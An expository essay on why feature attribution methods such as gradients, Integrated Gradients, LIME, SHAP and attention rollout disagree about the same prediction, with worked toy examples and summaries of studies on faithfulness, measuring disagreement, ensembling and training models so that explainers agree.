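# What to conclude when explanation methods disagree about the same prediction

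## The methods, and one sentence on which they disagree

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. Each method takes the model and one input, and scores each part of the input (such as a word, a pixel or a table column) by how much it contributed to the output. Developers use the scores to catch models that rely on something irrelevant, such as a doctor's mark on a medical image. Auditors use them to examine decisions a model has already made. Related methods score parts of the network instead, such as layers, attention heads or single neurons. Dozens of methods exist, and two of them applied to the same prediction often disagree.

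*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) opens with an example in which four common methods disagree. The researchers applied them to one prediction by a copy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which had learned to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Gradient size ranked "eastwood" as the most important token in the sentence (a token is a word or a piece of one), gradient times input and LIME ranked it last, and Integrated Gradients ranked it somewhere in the middle. Bastings and colleagues think that a developer who suspects the model of tying certain names to good or bad reviews would probably not know whether this example counts for or against the suspicion. They go on to test the methods on shortcuts they planted themselves.

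To see how this can happen one has to look at what each method calculates.

### Methods that score the input

Here f(x) is the model's output for one class, x₁ to xₙ are the features of the input x, and x′ is the baseline, a reference input that a method compares x to.

**Gradient.** The score of feature i is the slope of the output with respect to that feature:

∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

The gradient with respect to xᵢ measures how fast the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers, so the gradient for one token is also a vector and has to be reduced to a single number. The version that ranked "eastwood" highest uses the vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which is never negative.

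**Gradient times input.** Here the score is the slope multiplied by the feature's value:

xᵢ × ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

Gradient-times-input multiplies each feature's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. For a token, it takes the dot product of the token's gradient and its embedding. The idea comes from linear models, where the product is weight times value, which is exactly what the feature adds to the output. In a nonlinear model, the product estimates how much the output would fall if the feature went to zero, using only the slope at the input x.

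These two scores use the same gradient but can rank tokens in opposite orders. In an invented example with two-number embeddings, token A has gradient (3, −4) and embedding (0.4, 0.8), and token B has gradient (1, 0) and embedding (2, 0). The gradient lengths are 5 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks first. The dot products are 1.2 − 3.2 = −2 for A and 2 for B, so A ranks last. A similar effect may partly explain the disagreement over "eastwood". A token that counts strongly against the predicted class has a long gradient and a strongly negative dot product, and a list sorted by length doesn't show the sign. This can't be the full explanation, because Integrated Gradients scores also have signs, and that method ranked the token in the middle.

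**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a defect of plain gradients. Let f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2 the output has gone up by 1, and x is the only thing that changed, yet the slope at x = 2 is zero. Their remedy adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

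IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. In practice a program averages the gradient at points along the line, between 20 and 300 of them by the paper's estimate. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), so the whole change in output is divided among the features. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. It also makes the scores depend on the baseline x′. For an image the usual baseline is a black picture. For text it may be a vector of zeros or the embedding of the placeholder token that BERT uses for a masked word, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either.

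The output f is also a choice. A two-class classifier computes a raw score and converts it into a probability p. The gradient of p equals the gradient of the raw score times p(1 − p). This factor is the same for every token, so switching between the raw score and p doesn't change the rankings by gradient or by gradient times input. The factor varies along the path used by Integrated Gradients, so that method's ranking can change. Bastings and colleagues found this pattern, with only Integrated Gradients giving appreciably different results among the gradient-based methods they ran.

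**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, do without gradients. LIME makes many copies of the sentence with random words blanked out, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model g to the results. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy and z′ the list of ones and zeros recording which words it kept. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks with the distance D between copy and original, and Ω(g) keeps the linear model short. The coefficient on a word is its score. Ribeiro and colleagues ask that g match the model near the input in question and nowhere else. The user decides how far "near" reaches by setting σ.

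**Shapley values.** These come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's output when it has only the features in the set S. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i when the features arrive in random order. So φᵢ is the average effect of adding the feature, over all orders.

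Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so v(S) needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define it as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. In practice they approximate this, for instance by filling in the missing features with values from other data. They call the result SHAP. They also prove that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores account for the full output, an absent feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same regardless of which other features are present.

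The theorem shows that LIME and SHAP can use the same regression with different weights. LIME's weights drop as a copy loses more words. The weights that yield Shapley values are symmetric, so a nearly empty copy counts as much as a nearly complete one. With four words, a copy that keeps one or three words has weight 0.25, and a copy that keeps two has weight 0.125. Lundberg and Lee call LIME's weights heuristic and show that, in general, these weights do not yield Shapley values.

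**Removing or restoring one feature.** The simplest test removes feature i from the full input and records the drop in output, f(x) − f(x without i). The reverse test starts from the baseline, adds only feature i, and records the gain. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows how close these two tests are to LIME and SHAP. It covers 26 published methods and specifies each by three choices: how to remove features, which output to observe, and how to summarize the results as one score per feature.

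### Two features, either of which is enough

A model with two features is small enough to run all of this by hand. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). It is the function behind an illustration in Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, who used it to show how gradients and single removals fail. One can read it as a review that contains both "superb" and "brilliant", where one word of praise is enough for the label "positive". The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

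At (1, 1) the sum is 2, past the point where the function flattens, so both slopes are 0 and gradient times input gives each feature 1 × 0 = 0. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Each slope is 1 for the first half of the line, where the sum is below 1, and 0 for the rest, so each feature gets 0.5. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. The first feature added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. Removing one feature from the full input doesn't change the output, since f(0, 1) is still 1, but adding one feature to the baseline raises it by 1.

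LIME's scores depend on the width of its neighbourhood. Suppose the fit uses all four on-off combinations and an intercept, and each missing feature multiplies a copy's weight by r. Each feature's coefficient is then r / (1 + r). If the neighbourhood is wide enough that distant copies count almost as much as near ones, r is close to 1 and each score is nearly 0.5, the Shapley value. In a narrow neighbourhood, both r and the scores are close to 0.

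The methods disagree because the two features are redundant. Either one alone is enough to produce the prediction, so removing one changes nothing while the other is present. The measured contribution of x₁ therefore depends on the value of x₂. Removal keeps x₂ at 1, restoring keeps it at 0, and Shapley values and Integrated Gradients take some average of the two cases. With two features, the Shapley value is exactly the average of the removal effect and the restoring effect.

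The opposite case is f = x₁ × x₂, where the output is 1 only if both features are present, so neither has any effect alone.

| Score for each feature at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | min(x₁ + x₂, 1): either is enough | x₁ × x₂: both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, r = 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
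| Removing one feature | 0 | 1 |
| Restoring one feature | 1 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, which look like a sensible compromise in the first column and are often recommended for cases like it, return (0.5, 0.5) for both models. Those numbers alone don't show whether the model would change its answer if one of the features were removed. The single-removal test does show this, although it looks foolish in the first column. Gradient times input has a different fault in the second column, where its attributions add up to 2 for an output of 1.

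Integrated Gradients and Shapley values match here because the two features are interchangeable, but they can also differ. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients returns (1, 0) because x₁ is always the smaller value on the straight line from baseline to input, so every increase in output comes through it. Shapley returns (0.5, 0.5) because the output stays at 0 until both features have been switched to their input values, whichever is switched first. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

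### Attention rollout

The methods so far treat the model as a function, though some need its gradients. Attention rollout also gives each input token a score, but it computes the scores from the internals of one kind of network, transformers such as BERT. In each layer of a transformer, every token's vector takes in a weighted mix of the vectors of the tokens it attends to. The weights form a matrix A, whose row i shows how token i divides its attention, and each row sums to 1.

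People used to read these weights directly as importance. The trouble is that by the upper layers every vector is already a blend. When token 2 attends to itself in layer 2, it attends to a vector that may by then consist largely of token 1. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, therefore trace the weights back to the input by multiplying the matrices of successive layers. They also allow for the residual connection, the route by which each vector passes through a layer and has the attention output added to it. They average A over the layer's attention heads and mix it half and half with the identity matrix I:

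Â = (A + I) / 2, rollout = Âᴸ × … × Â² × Â¹

L is the number of layers, and superscripts are layer numbers. In this example, the input has two tokens and the model has two layers. Token 1 attends only to itself. Token 2 attends to tokens 1 and 2 with weights (0.8, 0.2) in layer 1 and (0.4, 0.6) in layer 2. The prediction comes from token 2's final vector.

In layer 1, the corrected row for token 2 is half of (0.8, 0.2) plus half of (0, 1), or (0.4, 0.6). In layer 2, it is half of (0.4, 0.6) plus half of (0, 1), or (0.2, 0.8). Token 1 keeps the row (1, 0) in both layers. Multiplying the two corrected matrices shows that token 2's final vector draws 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 from token 1 and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 from token 2. Rollout therefore ranks token 1 first, whereas the last layer's raw attention, (0.4, 0.6), ranks token 2 first.

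The reversal is weak evidence because it depends on the one-half share, which is a convention. If attention had a share of 0.4 in each layer and the residual connection 0.6, the same sum would give (0.43, 0.57), which restores the raw order. Without the residual connection, it would give (0.88, 0.12). A real network has no such fixed share, because how much a layer changes a vector depends on the sizes of the vectors involved.

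Abnar and Zuidema write that they make many simplifying assumptions, and later papers describe what the formula omits. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, point out that rollout averages all heads equally and leaves out the classifier on top of the network, which gradients do cover. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout is not specific to a class, so the film review would get the same scores whether one is explaining "positive" or "negative". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) says that rollout describes how attention spreads influence between features, and explicitly does not treat it as the exact course of the network's hidden states.

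Still, attention rollout does better than raw attention in some settings. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then compared attention scores with the effect of blanking out each token in turn. The rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. When they used film-review sentences, a small relative of BERT, and input gradients as the comparison, the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout, both close to zero. Agreement with the blank-out test is also useful only where that test is reliable, and in the toy review it gives both words of praise a score of zero.

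### Methods that score internal components

Activation patching asks about a different object. Its scores belong to places inside the network, such as the output of one layer at one token, or one attention head. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to look for where a language model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran the model on the normal prompt, ran it again with noise added to the words "Space Needle", and then repeated the noisy run with one internal state h reset to its value from the normal run. The score of h is the probability of "Seattle" that the reset brings back:

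effect of h = P(answer | noisy run, h restored) − P(answer | noisy run)

Researchers now more often produce the second run with a different prompt, and they can patch in either direction between the intact run and the damaged one.

Each patch costs another run of the model, and a large network has a great many components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient. With a for the component's activation in the run under study and a* for its value in the other run, the estimate is

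(a* − a) · ∂f / ∂a

This method applies gradient times input to the model's internal activations, with a second run in place of the zero baseline. Like gradient times input, it gives an estimate of zero if f has levelled off at a, whatever the true effect.

Methods can also disagree when components are redundant. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two components in parallel, either of which can produce the output. Restoring one of them in a damaged run brings the answer back, but damaging one in an intact run doesn't change it. These results are in the first column of the table above, in the last two rows.

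A patching map and a list of word scores do not in themselves contradict each other. By layer 8, the state at the position of "eastwood" also contains information from the rest of the sentence. A conflict arises when someone uses both results to make claims about the same thing, such as whether the model used the name.

### Faithful, plausible, and wrong

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They suggest that this may be the worst case, because the judge will act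 on it.

They also warn against letting users decide which explanation is right. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users will make better decisions because they learn to distrust predictions with odd-looking highlights, even though none of the highlights have anything to do with how the model decided. For the same reason, an auditor cannot choose between the four scores for "eastwood" by asking which looks right. A low score looks plausible because a name is a silly reason to call a film good, but that score would be misleading if the model has learned a prejudice about names.

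One of two conflicting explanations can be wrong simply because it was miscalculated. Integrated Gradients with too few points on the path will give scores that do not sum to f(x) − f(x′), and LIME with too few altered copies will give different scores on the next run. Errors like these can be detected without comparing the two methods.

More often, each score is calculated correctly and the error is in what someone concludes from it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe heat maps as claims about which parts of the input matter more to the model's decision, and such claims can be tested. In the toy model, the slope is zero at (1, 1), but it would be wrong to conclude that neither feature matters, because setting both to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. A reader could also easily conclude from the Shapley score of 0.5 that the output depends on x₁ being present, which is false too.

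Two explanations can also differ without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1). Integrated Gradients returns (0.5, 0.5) with a baseline of (0, 0), but (0, 1) with a baseline of (1, 0), because only x₂ differs between that baseline and the input. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and each attribution is correct for its baseline.

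The length of the gradient for "eastwood" means that a small shift in that token's embedding, in the most effective direction, changes the output more than an equal shift for any other token. LIME's coefficient means that, among copies of the sentence with words blanked out, including "eastwood" supports the predicted class less than including any other word, or counts against it more. Both can be true of the same model. Neither finding quite matches the developer's hypothesis, which was about how names affect labels.

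The phrase "how the model reached its output" is still ambiguous, however carefully the baseline is chosen. Suppose a second network first computes a = min(x₁, 1), then b = min(x₂, 1 − a), and outputs a + b. For non-negative inputs, it gives the same outputs as min(x₁ + x₂, 1). But at (1, 1) it has a = 1 and b = 0, so x₁ supplied the whole output and x₂ contributed nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that two networks which compute the same function should get the same attributions, and Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) for both. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many published tests of faithfulness rest on a related assumption, that models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second network is a counterexample to that assumption. For an auditor, (0.5, 0.5) is a fair summary of how the output depends on the input, but it is wrong about which input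 the network used at (1, 1), which the auditor could learn only by inspecting a and b.

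## How often explanations disagree, and whether a consensus can be trusted

The conflicts described so far come from one film review and a few toy functions. To find out how common they are in practice, Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). All 25 used LIME, SHAP or gradient methods at work. Twenty-two (88%) said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they often get explanations that disagree in some way.

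The interviewees didn't mind differences in the raw scores, which all but one said aren't directly comparable across methods, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of the output. They did mind when two methods ranked different features at the top, and most also cared about the order of the top features (18 people) and their signs (19). One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Sixteen also compare particular pairs of features, such as whether salary matters more than credit score.

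### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues defined six measures based on these complaints. Let A and B be two explanations of the same prediction. Let top(A) be the k features with the largest scores in A, ignoring sign, and define top(B) the same way for B. Let C be the features in both top(A) and top(B), and let # mean "the number of".

The last column of the table shows the measures applied to an invented loan decision, with k = 3. Explanation A assigns 0.5 to income, −0.4 to debt, 0.2 to age and 0.1 to job tenure. Explanation B assigns 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2 to the same features, in the same order.

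| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | #C / k | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | #(features in C with the same rank in A and B) / k | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | #(features in C with the same sign in A and B) / k | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | #(features in C with the same rank and sign) / k | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks | 0.4 |
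| Pairwise rank agreement | #(pairs of features in the same order in A and B) / (n(n − 1)/2) | 4/6 |

The last two measures cover a set of n features that the user chooses, which can include every feature. Rank correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and its formula assumes no ties. The other measures range from 0 to 1.

These values are hard to interpret without knowing what two random rankings would score. With seven features and k = 5, two top-five lists must share at least three features, and random lists share 71% of their features on average. A feature agreement of 0.7 on a seven-feature problem is therefore no better than chance. Random rankings score lower on rank agreement, because two random rankings of seven features match at any given position only one time in seven.

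### What six methods gave on real data

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP that uses a LIME-style regression), the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added.

Two of the four datasets were tables. One had seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models learned to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial program used by judges, had rated each defendant high or low risk. The other, German Credit, had 20 facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants. On each table the researchers trained a logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network, though the gradient methods could run only on the logistic regression and the neural network. They also trained a recurrent network to sort news items into four topics,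 and used a ready-made image classifier, ResNet-18. The number of models is given as eight in the preprint and six in the version published in 2024. Six matches the number of model types.

The researchers increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much, and on COMPAS they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets of the seven features. Sampling noise therefore can't explain much of the disagreement described below.

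For the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. On those defendants, one method tended to rank high the features that the other ranked low, so the two agreed less than random rankings would. Rank agreement was lower on German Credit than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this is because German Credit has more features. Some of the drop is expected by chance, since random rankings match on average at one position in 20 on German Credit and one in seven on COMPAS.

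On news text, with k set to 11, a quarter of the average length, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Two random rankings of 44 words would score about 0.02, so the methods agree more than chance would predict, but someone who reads only the top of the list would see a different ranking from each method.

For images, agreement varied with the unit being scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. The two pairs differ in method as well as unit, so these figures don't show that larger units would have made the gradient methods agree. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* analyzes the effect of grouping mathematically.

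### How people choose between conflicting explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people (24 according to the paper's introduction) pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which one they would rely on. About half were academics and half worked in industry. According to the appendix, the researchers chose for each pair of methods the defendant whose two explanations correlated best. Even so, participants said in 68% of responses that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

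Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts in which it appeared, and gradient times input in 7.0%. Of the reasons they gave, 33% concerned the method's reputation, such as a better theory or a newer paper. Another 32% were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are the right tools for tabular data. In 38% of cases, participants answered "it depends" instead of choosing.

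Hardly any of this bears on whether the explanation is faithful to the network. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned against. For example, one participant observed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and that this "could be a sign of a biased underlying data distribution". In an audit of a criminal risk score, that is a reason to investigate the model rather than to prefer a different method.

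Fourteen people also told the researchers that they run into disagreements in their everyday work. Seven follow a personal rule of thumb, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five have no way of resolving the conflict, and two would measure how faithful each explanation is. The preprint's introduction reports that 86% of responses, or 12 of these 14 people, described arbitrary heuristics or no solution. The group is small, but practitioners' preference for KernelSHAP is not evidence that KernelSHAP is right.

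### Similar models, one method

People sometimes confuse disagreement between explanation methods with disagreement between models explained by the same method. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. Their average accuracies were similar, from 0.79 to 0.83. The study compared SHAP scores between pairs of models, using only the cases on which all five models made the same prediction (about 68%).

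The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. In 76.8% of comparisons on 20 of the datasets, the two models' top three features differed. For COMPAS defendants whom both models rated high-risk, the tree model XGBoost gave the most weight to prior convictions (38%), while logistic regression gave the most to age (42%).

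Thackshanaramana argues that SHAP scores from tree and linear models must differ wherever the data contain interactions between features, because tree models can represent those interactions and linear models can't. A controlled experiment on 20 datasets seems to confirm this. SHAP scores from XGBoost and logistic regression models trained on the same data had an average correlation of 0.369, while those from two XGBoost runs with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. But XGBoost makes no random choices under its default settings, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice, and the comparison between different tree models is more informative. Two other results complicate the explanation. Pairs of neural networks had correlations below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons, although both came from the same family, and the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs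 shrank from 0.261 to 0.078 when LIME replaced SHAP on five datasets.

These explanations may all be correct. The models agree on the cases in the comparison, but they are different functions and would give different predictions on other inputs, so their SHAP scores should differ. A defendant scored by XGBoost is entitled to an explanation of XGBoost, even if the logistic regression would have relied on different features. The disagreement matters more when someone concludes that prior convictions are what predicts reoffending because one model relied on them, since an almost equally accurate model supports a different conclusion. Developers also have some power over the official reason for a decision, because they choose which model to deploy.

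### The case for averaging

If no one can say which method is right, an obvious response is to combine them. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, give the best argument for doing so. Suppose a true explanation E* exists. Each method returns an explanation Eⱼ, and Ē is the average of them all. Then

average of ‖Eⱼ − E*‖² = ‖Ē − E*‖² + average of ‖Eⱼ − Ē‖²

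The left side is the typical error of a single method. On the right, the first term is the error of the average, and the second is the spread of the methods around it. The spread can't be negative, so the average is never worse than the typical method, and its advantage grows as the methods disagree more. If a feature's true score is 0.6 and two methods return 0.4 and 0.8, each has a squared error of 0.04 and the average has none. This holds even if we don't know which method is good and the errors aren't independent, but independence determines how large the benefit is. If J methods have errors that are independent, equally large and zero on average, averaging them reduces the expected squared error to 1/J of a single method's.

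Rieger and Hansen tested averaging explanations on five image classifiers. They removed the regions that an explanation ranked highest and measured how fast the output fell. The best single method differed from network to network. The average of five gradient-based methods beat the best of them on four networks and tied with it on the fifth. On ResNet101, the average scored 81.1, against 77.8 for the best single method. Averaging is therefore useful when you can't tell in advance which method suits a network, provided the removal test is a good measure of an explanation's quality. Rieger and Hansen also present evidence that averaging several methods makes explanations much less vulnerable to attacks that slightly alter an image to change its explanation but not its prediction.

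Later work weights the methods unequally. Pirie (2025), in *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, describes a system called AGREE, which gives more weight to robust methods:

1. AGREE finds the closest case that belongs to a different class from the one it is explaining, and then the case of the original class that lies nearest to that neighbour.
2. It generates a series of intermediate cases between the original and this second case, and runs every explanation method on each of them.
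3. For each method it draws two curves, one showing how similar the intermediate cases are to the original and the other showing how similar their explanations are. A robust method's explanations change in step with the cases, so its curves have similar shapes and little area between them.
4. It converts these scores into weights and takes the weighted average of the explanations.

In Pirie's tests of faithfulness, the weighted average and the plain mean did best, with similar results when the methods were equally robust. Both beat keeping only the most robust explanation, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from averaging. Robustness is also a doubtful proxy for faithfulness. A method that returned the feature values as scores would get a perfect score in step 3, because its explanations would change exactly as the cases did, even though its output would contain no information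 about the model.

*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) combines the scores from several methods using weights found by optimisation, for example to make the combined scores change as little as possible when the input changes slightly. It proves that the combination's quality, on the chosen measure, is at least the weighted average of the individual methods' quality. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) addresses conflicting signs. If three methods give a feature the scores v, v and −2v, the mean is zero and the feature looks irrelevant, although every method gave it a nonzero score. The paper instead averages ranks and penalises features whose sign the methods disagree on, which lowers their importance without reducing it to zero.

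### When averaging fails

The guarantee is only that the combined score's squared error won't exceed the methods' average squared error, so a single method can still be more accurate. Averaging also can't remove an error that the methods share. Suppose again that the true score is 0.6, but the two methods return 0.8 and 1.0, both too high. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. The combined score of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.09, slightly below that average but more than twice the first method's error.

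Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, measured how much this matters. They combined ten attribution methods on ordinary photographs and three sets of medical images, using the plain average and four voting rules. The theory behind the voting rules assumes that each method produces a ranking π independently, with probability

P(π | π*) ∝ exp(−γ d(π, π*))

where π* is the correct ranking, d is the distance between two rankings, and γ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. In other words, each method is a noisy copy of one right answer, and large errors are rarer than small ones.

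Combining all ten methods often did worse than using the best one. Xu and colleagues tested explanations of ResNet-18 on photographs by masking the image patches each explanation ranked highest. A lower classifier score is better, because masking patches that matter should hurt the classifier. The score was 0.34 for the best single explanation, 0.37 for the plain average and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the voting rules. When Xu and colleagues kept only enough of the top explanations to fit the assumed noise model, the voting rules improved to between 0.30 and 0.32. They conclude that filtered ensembles consistently beat the best single explanation, but their results are more mixed. On a second masking measure for the same photographs, the best single explanation scored 0.34 and the filtered ensembles scored between 0.37 and 0.43.

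Nobody knows the correct ranking π*, so Xu and colleagues' filter measures how far each method's ranking lies from the ensemble's instead. This can show that a group of methods agree closely, but not that their rankings are close to π*. A method that is right when the rest are wrong will look like noise. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether any ground-truth process generated the explanations.

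They also note that the methods are not independent, because they all explain the same model. This made little difference in their experiments, but they varied only whether the models had been trained on separate data. The methods could still depend on one another because they share parts of their formulas.

A linear model, which outputs Σ wᵢxᵢ plus a constant, shows this dependence clearly. The gradient for feature i is wᵢ. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and since the gradient is the same everywhere, it also returns wᵢ. Gradient times input returns wᵢxᵢ, and so does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. The four methods therefore form two pairs, and each pair agrees perfectly whatever the weights are. Krishna and colleagues found the same pairs in their COMPAS models. Gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly on every measure, as did gradient times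 input and Integrated Gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. LIME and KernelSHAP, which agreed so well on image regions, are also related through the regression they share.

Whether explanation methods produce a majority depends partly on which methods are included. The four gradient methods above split two against two on COMPAS, so adding one more variant of either kind could create a majority. Averaging also reduces error less when the methods' errors are correlated. If the errors of J methods have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging leaves a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/J of a single method's expected squared error. Five independent methods would leave 20% of it. With a correlation of 0.8, five methods leave 84%, and adding more methods with the same correlation could not bring it below 80%.

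A more basic objection is that there may be no single E* for the methods to approximate. In the two toy models of the previous section, the scores from removing a feature and from restoring it are both exact, so averaging them cancels no error. The average is 0.5 in both models, so it can't show whether one feature is enough or both are necessary.

### Training a model so that its explainers agree

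Instead of combining explanations afterwards, a developer can train the model so that they don't conflict in the first place. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

The disagreement term falls as two explanations of the same prediction become more correlated. It combines the correlation of their scores with the correlation of their ranks. The setting λ controls the weight of agreement relative to accuracy. Schwarzschild and colleagues used the gradient and Integrated Gradients as the two explanations, and trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets.

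On housing data, with λ = 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96% on cases the network hadn't seen. Agreement also rose between methods not used in the training, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and all the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

To check whether the networks had only learned to produce matching but uninformative explanations, the researchers added random features, which can't help with prediction, and counted how often one of them appeared among the top five. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened 11.8% of the time after ordinary training and 9.1% after training for agreement, compared with over 98% by chance. For SmoothGrad on the bank marketing data, the rate fell from 43.1% to under 1%. So the explanations still separate useful features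 from useless ones, but they may not rank the useful ones correctly.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the networks became more linear as λ increased. That makes sense, since the easiest way to make the average slope along a path match the slope at its end is to keep the slope constant. But greater linearity doesn't fully explain the rise in agreement, because another way of making networks more linear hardly increased it.

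In the toy model, one such change is to replace min(x₁ + x₂, 1) with (x₁ + x₂)/2. The output at (1, 1) is still 1, and gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values, LIME, removal and restoring now all give each feature 0.5. But a review with only one word of praise now scores 0.5 instead of 1. The methods agree because the new model no longer treats the two words as substitutes, so their agreement reveals nothing about the original model.

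For a developer who trains for agreement before deployment, this may be a fair trade, since the easier model is the one that makes the decisions. Retraining doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a decision an existing model has already made. A retrained network is a different model, and its explanations account for the old decision no better than the logistic regression's SHAP scores account for a decision by XGBoost. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that better consensus doesn't inherently make a model more interpretable. They value it as a sanity check and because it makes the choice of method matter less.

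### Disagreement as a sign of where to look

Comparing methods also has a more modest use that doesn't require the majority to be right. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) built a display that shows three attribution methods side by side for one random forest, along with counts of the if-then rules in its trees. They treat a conflict over a feature as a sign that an analyst should look at it more closely, not as something to average away. They also state that agreement doesn't show the model to be correct, fair or causally valid.

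On the German Credit data, TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME all indicated that long loans and large amounts push towards a "bad risk" prediction, and the rules generally supported this. For "other installment plans", the three methods agreed, but the rules indicated the opposite effect. A simple vote would have missed that conflict. The rules aren't necessarily right, though, since each rule counts the same whether it affects many applicants or almost none.

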